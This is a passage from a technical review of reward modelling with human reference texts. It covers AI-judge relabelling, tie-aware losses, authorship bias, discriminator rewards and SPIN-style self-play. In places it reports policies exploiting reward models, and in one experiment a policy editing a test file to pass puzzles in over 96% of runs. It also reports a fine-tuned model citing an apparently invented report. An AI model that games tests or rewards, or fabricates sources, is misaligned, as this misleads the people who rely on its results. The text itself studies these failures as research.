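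*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) also reports both real improvement and bias. When a metric was used to select the training data, the resulting model scored especially well on that metric and related ones. Most other metrics also showed improvement, but differences between their results made it hard to tell which metric had selected the best data. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sensibly guards against this bias by using one metric to choose among candidate translations, several different metrics to measure the result, and human ratings of a sample.

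The problem is easier to see when the judge measures only a narrow aspect of quality. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop models from omitting or inventing content. Their judge was a program that matches words between a source text and its translation, and it scored each translation by the share of source words with a match. The candidates were the human translation, one from ChatGPT and one from a commercial translation service. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates and dropped pairs less than 5 points apart on a 100-point scale.

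Most of the preferred texts came from ChatGPT, and many of the human translations were rejected. Some of those may well have been poor, but a translator who rephrases a sentence freely also leaves source words unmatched. The trained model showed promise in reducing omissions and invented content, as intended. Results for overall quality were mixed, with BLEU rising slightly and COMET falling. A text that copies the source can also score well because nearly every word matches, so Wu and colleagues needed a separate filter to remove such texts.

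Relabelling doesn't necessarily remove source cues either. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's translations above the human text in 73% of the sentences into English. In a set labelled that way, authorship predicts the label 73% of the time, and a reward model can lower its loss by learning to favour text that looks machine-written. This shortcut gives mostly correct answers if the metric is right about quality, but if the metric just favours the model's style regardless of quality, the new labels are biased towards machine text as the old ones were towards human text.

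The judge also has to be more accurate than the label it replaces. Suppose the human text is better in 69% of pairs and a metric picks the better text 58% of the time, with random errors. When this metric picks the model's text, the human text is still better in 62% of cases, so changing those labels introduces more errors than it fixes. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, the figure drops to 40%, and changing the labels reduces errors. If the human and model texts are equally likely to be better, any judge that beats chance will improve on the source label.

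### Asking people about the hard pairs

An AI judge can be good enough for some pairs in a set and not for others. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for generated video with sound. Their easy pairs contained one clip from a weaker video model and one from a stronger model, while their hard pairs contained two clips that the same model had made from the same prompt. In separate trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators on 80% of 200 easy pairs but only 60% of 200 hard pairs.

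If the human choice is treated as correct, a label that matches it 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits of information, and one that matches it 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits. The researchers used Gemini's answers for the easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones. Lambert puts the price of human preference data at a dollar or more per comparison, so a set that size would cost over $9,000.

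The annotators chose the better clip and marked their reasons, such as sound quality or how well the sound fitted the picture. Gemini still wrote the explanations from which the reward model learned to reason. Huang and colleagues kept an explanation only if its verdict matched the annotator's and it scored the preferred clip higher on every point the annotator had marked. This left explanations for 4,436 of the 9,146 pairs. In the last stage of training, they returned to nearly all the hard pairs and rewarded the model for agreeing with the human choices and reasons.

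The reward model agreed with people on 76% of new easy pairs, 66% of new hard pairs, and 63% of pairs from video generators absent from its training data. The starting model scored 63%, 55% and 55%. Seven other metrics scored between 50% and 57% overall. In a final test, 20 people made 4,000 choices among clips from three versions of a video generator and picked the version trained with the new reward model 62% of the time.

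Whether 66% accuracy is low depends on how often two people agree about such pairs. If they agree only 70% of the time, the reward model has little left to learn. A tie option would have separated pairs whose two items are equally good from pairs with a small but real difference.

### Labels that admit a tie

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added ties to the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that a judge notices a difference only above some threshold $\alpha$. With a score gap $g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the three outcomes have the probabilities

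$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(g - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-g - \alpha),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g-\alpha) - \sigma(-g-\alpha).$$

If $\alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, two texts with equal scores tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. For the *Chaka* pair, which has a gap of 1.5, the published translation wins 60% of the time, the machine translation wins 7% of the time, and they tie 33% of the time. Bradley–Terry gave 82% and 18%. A tie is the most likely verdict when the gap is below 0.85.

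Davidson's alternative model (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If it is set so that equal texts again tie half the time, the two *Chaka* translations have a 46% and a 10% chance of winning, with a 44% chance of a tie. The odds between them are about 4.5 to 1, the same as under Bradley–Terry.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) build both models into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the winner is preferred. For a tied pair, it is the negative log of the probability of a tie, and minimising it pulls the reward gap between the two texts towards zero.

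The experiments covered translation and Reddit summaries. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT scored them against the human reference. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores made a tied pair. When ordinary DPO treated the tied pairs as wins for the slightly higher-scoring text, its results got worse on every task. The variants that recorded the ties as ties did about as well as DPO on the clear pairs alone, and they kept the policy closer to the starting model.

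Including the tied pairs had a larger effect on which pairs the models could identify. On new translation pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear ones and 33% of the ties. Training on both kinds with the Rao–Kupper loss changed these figures to 75% and 72%. The model trained without ties usually gave one text of a tied pair a winning probability close to 0 or 1. Filtering out ties therefore tends to produce a reward model that predicts a clear winner in every pair, and a policy trained on its rewards will optimise for score differences between equally good texts.

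BLEURT scores determined which pairs counted as ties and were also used to grade the translations, so the results show that a policy can learn BLEURT's ties, but not whether people would have called the same pairs ties.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) gives the same reason for training its video reward model with a tie model: plain Bradley–Terry often leaves sizeable score gaps between tied videos. It sets the tie parameter, which corresponds to $e^\alpha$ in the Rao–Kupper formula, to 5, whereas Chen and colleagues used 3. At 5, the formula gives equal items a two-thirds chance of tying. A developer with judged pairs can estimate the parameter from how often the judges declare ties.

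### Pairs made to be equal

Ties can also come from construction. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) made "neutral" pairs to teach a reward model which features to ignore, and trained on them with the loss

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(g) + \log\sigma(-g)\big].$$

In a tied pair, each text counts as half a winner. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.95 when they differ by 1.5. This method needs no threshold, and on average it has the same effect as assigning winners at random, as Moya and colleagues did, but without the added noise.

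The simplest way to make a neutral pair is to attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so neither deserves a higher score, however long or well formatted it is. Another way is to have a language model rewrite the worse of two answers to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

The training data combined neutral pairs with pairs in which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged one quality, such as factual accuracy. With a 9-billion-parameter base model and a Bradley–Terry reward model, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. Including any kind of neutral pair gave better results than leaving them all out. The unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while the matched rewrites worked best on a test that rewords text without changing its meaning. On RewardBench's hard chat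 questions, however, the method scored 65.8%, below the 69.2% of an earlier approach.

Srivastava and colleagues didn't try this on human references, but reference pairs would suit it. Pairing a human text and a model's text with a prompt that neither answers creates a tie that needs no annotation, and it trains the reward model to ignore cues to which source wrote each text. Matched rewrites would work only where the human text is better. A language model can correct its own text to match the human's content and keep its own style, but if it rewrites the human text, the human style will probably disappear.

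### Offsets and weights

A tie label deals with pairs that have no winner. Among the pairs that have one, an offset asks for a wider gap where the preference is stronger. The version of Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, is

$$L_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(g - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha \log\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $g$ is the gap in the policy's implied scores, $s$ is a quality score from a person or a program, and $\alpha$ (here a scaling factor) is usually 1. On a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0 and a six-point difference gives 1.79. If the policy's gap is 1.5, the loss is 0.20 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second, so training keeps widening the second gap for longer. A constant offset turns this into the Rao–Kupper loss for a win.

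The Reddit test used summaries that people had already rated from 1 to 7. GPT-4 compared outputs on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures and preferred the offset model to plain DPO between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on the temperature. With 100 posts, only the 62% result is distinguishable from chance. The offset method did better in experiments that used small datasets to make text more positive or less toxic.

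The other way to use strength is to multiply each pair's loss by it, so that strong preferences count for more. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. It also tested a method that needs no ratings, in which a judge picks the stronger of two preferences and the gap of the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one.

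| Method | Wins against plain DPO | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 1 | 54.9% | 71.2% |
| Offset equal to the score difference | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 53.7% | 72.1% |
| Compared preferences, drawn at random | 62.4% | 71.1% |
| Compared preferences, each with two weaker ones | 57.8% | 80.0% |

Offsets based on strength clearly outperformed weighting here, though Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work on separate reward models in which weighting did better. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback determined the wins, and an independent reward model gave the same ranking.

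The version in the last row of the table trained on weak preferences much more often than the one above it. It reached by far the highest accuracy at predicting labels, yet its policy wrote worse answers than two of the other policies. The researchers suspect that it fitted noise in the weak preferences. When they replaced its strength labels with random ones, its accuracy went up slightly.

Offsets and weights both rely on the label to identify the better text correctly. If the source labels are left unchanged, both methods give the most influence to the pairs with the widest quality gaps, including those in which the human text was clearly worse. The log offset is undefined for those pairs because the score difference is negative.

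### What each repair costs and assumes

| Repair | What it needs for each pair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop near-tied pairs and keep source labels | A score for both texts | The human text wins most of the clear pairs |
| Relabel | A verdict: about a cent or less from an AI judge, $1 or more from a person | The judge is right more often than the source label and has no bias towards one source |
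| Mark as tied | A verdict with a tie option, or a score gap below a calibrated threshold | A tie means equal quality and not a difference that the judge missed |
| Weight or offset | A rating of strength, or a score difference | The label points the right way, and strengths mean the same from one prompt to the next |

In the example where source labels are right 69% of the time, 1,000 of them carry 109 bits, or 132 after filtering out the closer half. A judge that is right 77% of the time would supply about 220 bits, for about $10 if it is a model and at least $1,000 if it is a person. A metric that is right 58% of the time would supply 19 bits, so the developer would do better to keep the source labels, though at parity the metric would be an improvement.

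Marking ties adds little work once a judge is already reading the pairs. It is riskier when the judge is weak, because a judge that can't see a difference will call it a tie, and the reward model will then learn to ignore something that matters. Strength ratings have a similar problem. Because annotators who agree on which text is better may still give it different scores, Chittepu and colleagues ask for comparisons between preferences.

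A developer who is paying for verdicts can collect most of this at once by asking whether the first text is much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse. The developer can then read the label, any tie and the size of the offset from the answer, and can choose the loss after seeing how many ties there are.

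## Checking whether the reward model learned quality or authorship

A developer usually checks a trained reward model's accuracy on pairs kept out of training. If those pairs carry source labels and style, length or formatting reveals the author, high accuracy doesn't show that the model learned quality. In the earlier two-feature example, a reward model that had learned only style still agreed with 93% of the labels.

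Very high accuracy can be a bad sign. If the human text is better in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge of quality would agree with 70% of the source labels. A reward model that agrees with 97% of them must score the worse text higher in at least 27% of pairs.

### Five checks

The figures in this table are invented for a case in which judges preferred the human text in 70% of the reference pairs. One reward model responds only to quality and makes some mistakes, while the other responds only to authorship.

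| What the developer measures | Quality model | Authorship detector |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with source labels, all reference pairs | 66% | 97% |
| Agreement with judges, all reference pairs | 80% | 69% |
| Agreement with judges, pairs that the model's text won | 73% | 3% |
| Agreement with judges, two human texts | 75% | 50% |
| Agreement with judges, two model texts | 70% | 50% |
| Human text scored above a damaged copy of itself | 95% | 50% |
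| Agreement with judges, all reference pairs after paraphrasing | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement with source labels, closest half of the pairs | 52% | 97% |
| Agreement with source labels, clearest half of the pairs | 81% | 97% |

If the human text wins 70% of blind comparisons, a reward model that has only learned to detect authorship, and so always chooses the human text, is right on 70% of the judged pairs. It is wrong on every pair that the model's text won, so testing it on those pairs exposes the problem. A developer who has already run a blind comparison and kept those pairs out of training needs no further labels for this test, and 200 comparisons would contain 60 such pairs.

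A benchmark can miss a reward model that has learned authorship if the human text is always the right answer. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, tested reward models on sets of four stories, asking them to pick the one people preferred. Existing reward models did much worse when the best story was human-written, which suggests that they favour model-written text. The researchers' reward model did better on those sets, but so would an authorship detector. Its overall accuracy of 75% is more reassuring. Only about 250 of the 1,133 sets included a human story, so even if it got all of those right, its accuracy on the sets written entirely by models would be about 68%, compared with 25% for guessing.

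When both texts in a pair are human-written, or both are model-written, a reward model that only detects authorship has to guess which is better, unless the better texts also happen to sound more human. Pairs of human texts sometimes come with a rough quality label. Xia and colleagues used readership counts from a Chinese literary website, although a story can find readers for reasons other than quality. Pairs of outputs from the current policy need a judge to label them, but they are worth including because the reward model will make these comparisons during reinforcement learning.

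A reward model that has learned quality should score a human text above a damaged copy of it. The damage has to leave the style unchanged, so it is best done by hand, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or adding a negation. If a language model rewrites the ending of a human story instead, the new ending may sound like the model, and a reward model that only detects authorship could then pass. Even with hand edits, passing shows only that the reward model notices obvious errors, which a good policy rarely makes.

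**Paraphrased texts.** The developer has one language model rewrite both texts in each pair in the same style and at the same length, keeping the content. Length matters because *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that a discriminator (a model that estimates whether a person or the policy wrote a text) relied heavily on it when trained on whole stories. Paraphrasing can also remove real quality, since much of what a literary translator does well is style. Judges should therefore compare some of the rewritten pairs again to see whether the original verdicts still hold.

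One check is to compare the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs grouped into bands by the gap in quality between the two responses. A model that learned quality agrees with about half the source labels on near-tied pairs and with more of them as the gap widens, while one that learned authorship agrees equally often in every band. The gaps should come from judges' ratings or an independent score, since the reward model's own gaps would be wide wherever it recognised the author. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* split its held-out pairs into 20 bands and found that reward models trained by different methods differed mainly on the ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs, which overall accuracy hides.

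Most real reward models will fall somewhere between the two columns. The obvious next step is to retrain on pairs in which authorship no longer predicts the label, and there are a few ways to build such pairs.

### Putting both authors on both sides

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject the usual split, in which every expert text is a positive example and every policy text a negative one. They argue that it teaches a reward model to recognise style instead of good reasoning. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from examples of expert behaviour.) For problems with a final answer, they sort the solutions differently:

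| Author | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The original solution | A copy with errors inserted |
| Policy | A solution with the same final answer as the expert's | A solution with a different final answer |

The reward model is a classifier that scores the tokens of a solution by how likely they are to belong to the positive class. It keeps training alongside the policy.

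The researchers tested each part of this design on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The middle column below gives the improvement from sampling several solutions and choosing the one with the highest reward. The last column gives the chance that a correct solution scores above an incorrect one.

| Training examples | Problems solved | Gain from choosing by reward | Correct scored above incorrect |
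|---|---|---|---|
| Without answer agreement | 31% | +4 points | 62% |
| With answer agreement | 56% | +8 | 77% |
| Adding altered numbers | 58% | +10 | 78% |
| Adding swapped numbers | 56% | +15 | 84% |
| Adding flipped arithmetic signs | 56% | +18 | 85% |

Answer agreement accounts for nearly all of the policy's improvement. The damaged solutions hardly changed how many problems the policy solved, but they made the reward model better at ranking solutions. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with answer agreement, and to 0.54 with the full set of corruptions. With the full set, the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

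However, the labels changed along with the mix of authors. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no external answer checker, but if the expert's answer is right, checking whether a solution matches it also checks whether the solution's answer is right. The jump from 31% to 56% may owe as much to better labels as to the loss of the authorship cue. The damaged solutions are cleaner evidence on authorship because they add errors in the expert's own style.

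With larger models, the full method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, when the best of three reward versions was used for each. The clearest gains were on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8% of the problems with the full method, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 89.0% with a real answer checker. Language models had written the expert solutions in the other two datasets, so only the GSM8K results concern human references.

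Translation has no final answer to match. Two good translations of a paragraph almost never agree word for word, so a judge would have to decide which of the policy's translations count as positive. The damaged references are easier to apply to translation.

Xia and colleagues had the same trouble with fiction. Early experiments that trained on human stories against model stories led to "rapid convergence and suboptimal performance", which they attribute to surface differences as well as the large gap in quality. They switched to pairs in which two language models continued the same story. Only one model could see the human author's continuation, and they labelled its version as preferred. They checked only 20 of these pairs to see whether that version was better.

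About 10,000 of their 100,000 training pairs came from this method. Others paired two human stories, or a human story with a deliberately flawed rewrite, and over half were pairs of model stories judged by a language model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs raised its score on their benchmark from 53.5% to 75.0%, above GPT-4o's 66.3%, but that result can't be attributed to any one kind of pair.

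### Comparing web text with web text

Another way to remove the authorship cue is to leave out the model's text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text in two. The first part was the prompt, its true continuation was the preferred text, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch were the rejected texts. A batch of 32 passages gives each prompt 31 rejected continuations, for a total of 992 comparisons that require no human judgment.

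Both continuations in a pair come from the same kind of web page, so the reward model has to learn which one belongs to the prompt and can't succeed just by telling human writing from model writing.

After training on 11 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, and up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. It also gained 5.4 points on safety questions, which have little to do with the training text. These gains compare the model's peak scores during training with its scores before any reward training. Its average score was still only 36.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.0%.

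The gain depended on rejected texts that were hard to rule out. When the researchers cut passages only between sentences, the average gain was 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 when they cut anywhere. They explain that cutting only between sentences discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated text, whereas cutting anywhere kept neighbouring pieces of the same page together. The gain also rose with batch size, from 1.0 point with 8 passages to 7.7 with 32.

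Training the reward model on web text added little to the policies' gains. Reinforcement learning with the trained 7-billion-parameter reward model raised a small policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 42.0%. An untrained copy of the same reward model raised it to 39.9%, so the web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. The trained reward model also beat the untrained copy in the other three comparisons, by about a point each time. This consistency suggests that it learned something useful, but not much.

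A developer with human references could build similar pairs by matching each prompt's reference with references for other prompts. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to reject a translation of the wrong sentence. But the pairs would do little to teach it to distinguish a graceful translation of the right sentence from a clumsy one, which is harder.

### What the policy learns from an authorship detector

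If the reward model has learned authorship, reinforcement learning rewards the policy for sounding human. A fixed reward model keeps giving this reward even after the policy matches the human references. In the earlier semicolon example, the reward model gave a text a bonus of 0.81 for containing a semicolon. At $\beta = 0.1$, that bonus multiplies the odds of writing one by about 3,300. The optimal policy would go from using semicolons in 40% of its texts to using them in more than 99.9%, far above the human rate of 60%.

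In one version of Damani and colleagues' experiment on fixing bugs in Python programs, the policy's only reward was the score from a discriminator that compared its fixes with human ones. The policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but it did not fix more bugs. The human fixes worked and many of the policy's did not, so there was a real difference in quality to learn. The researchers suggest that the size of an edit is visible in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. The discriminator kept training along with the policy, so an outdated reward model did not cause the failure.

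### The archaic translations

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* includes three translation examples that appear to show a policy overshooting. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to translate between English and Chinese, trained a reward model on what they call human translation preferences, and showed the policy's output after 500, 800 and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

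A source sentence from *The Great Gatsby* describes a family that has been "prominent, well-to-do" in a Midwestern city for three generations. The starting model's translation left out that they were prominent and well-to-do. After 500 steps, the policy included both details, in ordinary modern Chinese. After 1,000 steps, it wrote in a classical style, using the pronoun *wu* for "my" and ending with the particle *yi*. It also garbled the location and described the family's standing as only somewhat above average.

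The same thing happened in English. The 500-step version of a famous Li Bai poem about moonlight and homesickness is plain and literal. The 1,000-step version begins "Before the bedded moon, the brightest light" and has the speaker "bend mine eyes to think of home". The third example, a sentence about a man confiding in the moon, also becomes more literary in Chinese, and here the researchers can fairly argue that the result is more expressive.

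In these samples, the style moved towards older literary language in both directions of translation, and the meaning of the *Gatsby* sentence got worse after 500 steps. A reward for sounding like a published book might produce both changes.

The examples cannot show that source labels caused the drift, because the paper doesn't describe the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this paper's, published their experiment with book translations a month later, so the reward model may well have learned from similar pairs. But judges who liked elegant phrasing could have produced the same drift. The researchers also chose the examples, and they give only three, without reward scores or ratings. Archaic English is also a defensible choice for an eighth-century poem. Xu and colleagues' printed examples use idioms and set phrases but nothing archaic, possibly because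 they stopped training early.

A developer who sees this kind of drift can test it by having judges compare outputs from earlier and later in training. If the reward keeps rising while judges prefer the earlier outputs, the policy has started to exploit the reward model. Fanconi and colleagues saw a related pattern in some runs, where the reward rose but the share of problems solved did not.

### When sounding human is the goal

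Sometimes a developer wants text that resembles human writing for its own sake. A programmer may prefer a small patch to a correct program rewritten from scratch, and readers may tire of stories that all have the same mood. Damani and colleagues handle this by keeping quality and likeness apart:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the output passes}] \times D,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. A test or a judge decides whether the output passes, and an output that fails earns nothing, however human it looks.

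Because the discriminator keeps training, it also corrects overshooting. If the policy put semicolons in nearly every text, an ideal discriminator would score texts with semicolons at about 0.38 and texts without them at over 0.99. The reward would then favour leaving semicolons out until the policy returned to the human rate of 60%, where both kinds of text would score 0.5.

In the bug-fixing experiment, the share of programs fixed rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests was also among the most accurate, but it tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to.

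For stories, a language model judged whether the policy's story beat a human one, and the discriminator saw short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text. The policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a different and stronger judge. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. (A human win rate of 78% also means that source labels would still have been right for most of these pairs, if the judge is reliable.)

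The last experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could cheat by editing the test file. With the combined reward, the policy's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time. Without the discriminator, it cheated more than 96% of the time. The examples came from another language model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them contained cheating. Cheating started to spread early in training but then fell back, probably because the discriminator had learned that cheating was far more common in the policy's output than in the examples. The discriminator would not protect against a fault that was equally common in both.

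Multiplying the two rewards mattered here because adding them would have favored cheating over honest failure. Suppose a cheating answer passes the test but looks only 5% likely to come from the examples, while an honest failure looks 50% likely. Adding the rewards gives 1.05 for cheating and 0.5 for the honest failure. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0, so cheating gains little, and an honest success with the same 50% likeness gets 0.5, ten times the reward for cheating.

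The method needs thousands of examples and a test or judge that the developer trusts reasonably well. Training two models against each other was also unstable, a problem that Damani and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate. The developer must choose what the discriminator sees, since that determines which human habits the policy copies. When the discriminator saw full stories instead of descriptions, the policy's output swung between long and short as it adjusted to the lengths the discriminator scored higher.

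## Continuing to train a model that has caught up with its references

A developer can use the same set of references for more than one round of training. After each round, the improved policy answers the same prompts, and its new answers replace the old ones as the rejected half of each reference pair. The comparison then keeps up with the policy, unlike a frozen reward model. But the human texts stay the same, so if the training works, the two halves of each pair become more alike every round until they barely differ.

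### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which needs only a difference in authorship, is the best-known loop of this kind. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe it as a game between two versions of one model. The older version answers every prompt in a fine-tuning set. The newer version starts as a copy and learns to favour the human answers over those of the older one. In the next round it writes the answers itself, and a new copy trains against them. The loss is

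$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_m \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_h$ is the human text, $y_m$ the model's text and $\pi_t$ the older version. This is the DPO loss with source labels and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, except that the model in the denominators changes every round.

Chen and colleagues prove that the loop stops only when the policy reproduces the distribution of the human texts. Half of the proof is the ln 2 bound: if the older version already writes as people do, any change raises the loss. For the other half, they consider a policy that jumps straight to the human distribution $p_h$, and calculate how its loss changes as $\lambda$ rises from zero. With the logistic loss, the initial slope is

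$$-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, p_h)\big].$$

The two divergences together measure how far the model's texts are from the human ones. While there is any distance, the slope is negative, so for a small enough $\lambda$ the jump lowers the loss, and the model's current weights can't be the best choice. As the distance shrinks, the slope gets closer to zero. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the human distribution exactly.

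How far the policy moves in one round depends on $\lambda$. The ideal next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_h(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

In the earlier semicolon example, 60% of the human texts and 40% of the model's had a semicolon. One round takes the model to exactly 60% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 44% with $\lambda = 5$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it overshoots to more than 99.9%, and the next round would swing even further the other way. Each round multiplies the gap in log-odds by $1 - 1/\lambda$, so the ideal loop converges only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, which is probably why Chen and colleagues could use 0.1 for their first three rounds. They raised it to 5 for the fourth, when the model was close to convergence.

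They started from a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, already fine-tuned on a chat dataset called UltraChat, and reused 50,000 of its prompts. The average score on six benchmarks rose as follows:

| | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 58.14 | |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

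Another pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the score to 57.23, so the model learned something from comparisons between the human texts and its own that it did not learn from more imitation.

The shrinking gains fit the theory, but part of the slowdown may come from smaller steps. The researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and the larger $\lambda$ in the fourth round further limited how far the policy could move. They didn't report how often the final policy's answers beat the references, so we can't tell how close it came to parity. The references were also not human texts, since UltraChat's answers came from an OpenAI model.

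In one of the printed examples, the policy learned the reference's disclaimer but not the caution behind it. The prompt was about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compared with growth in nearby towns, and the reference disclaimed access to the latest data. The fine-tuned model's original answer was that Horsham was growing "significantly" faster. After three rounds of SPIN, the model's answer began with a similar disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC with growth forecasts to one decimal place.

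### When the two texts are the same

Later experiments found less steady gains. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that SPIN's public code takes rejected texts from the two previous versions of the model, although the SPIN paper describes using only the latest. They tested both choices on a 2-billion-parameter model, with an added penalty for moving away from the base model. Over three rounds, the average score went from 46.6 to 46.7 with texts from one version and from 46.7 to 47.6 with texts from two. In *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B. The first round raised the average from 63.9 to 64.8, and three more rounds added less than 0.1.

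*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) offers an explanation. When the model's answer matches the human one word for word, the two terms inside the SPIN loss cancel, and the loss is ln 2 for every policy. All policies are then optimal, so the loss does not keep the model from drifting.

This is correct for identical texts, such as one-word answers. But two long texts from the same distribution rarely match word for word. In that case Chen and colleagues' theorem applies, and the loss is lowest if the policy doesn't change. Training is still noisy, because each pair pushes the policy towards one text and away from another that is just as good, and these pushes cancel only on average. Vanishing differences also can't explain all of the instability, because SPIN's average score in Wang and colleagues' run fell in the second round, when the policy had presumably not caught up with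 its references.

Their second objection is that SPIN rewards a change in probability, while generation depends on the probability itself. Suppose the older version of the model gives the human text a log-probability of −120 and its own text −80, and training changes these to −110 and −85. With $\lambda = 1$, the human text's implied reward is now 15 higher, but the model is still far more likely to generate the older version's text. In the second round of SPIN, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower probability.

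The proposed remedy, T-SPIN, drops the older version from the formula and adds a third text $y_0$, which the initial model wrote before any self-play:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y_h \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y_m \mid x)\big) - w \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y_m \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big).$$

The first term favours the human text over the latest model's text, and the second favours the latest model's text over the initial model's. If the human text and the latest model's text are the same, the first term is constant, but the second still distinguishes the latest model's text from the initial model's. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1 and $w$ was 0.1, except in the first round, when the latest model was still the initial model and $w$ was 0.

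Wang and colleagues trained Zephyr on 50,000 UltraChat answers and averaged ten benchmarks. The starting score was 38.6.

| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the third text | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.5 |

The third text made a difference of 1.7 points by the last round, and only the version of the loop that used it improved in every round. But 4.3 of the 4.9 points that T-SPIN gained overall came from two benchmarks, one on following instructions and one on school mathematics.

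The second term also relies on a source label, since it assumes that the latest model writes better than the initial one. That is usually safer than assuming that a person writes better than the latest model, and a developer can check it with a few comparisons. But the loss is no longer lowest when the policy matches the human texts. In a toy case with only two possible texts, one with a semicolon and one without, people choose the semicolon 60% of the time, the initial model chose it 40% of the time, and the policy has reached 60%. SPIN's loss would leave the policy there, while T-SPIN's loss is lowest at 52%. The first term alone would pull it to 50%, because with no older version in the formula, the only way to give both texts the same score is to make them equally likely. T-SPIN can therefore keep a model learning as it approaches parity but would not hold it there, though training probably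 stops long before this matters, and the benchmark scores show no sign of it.

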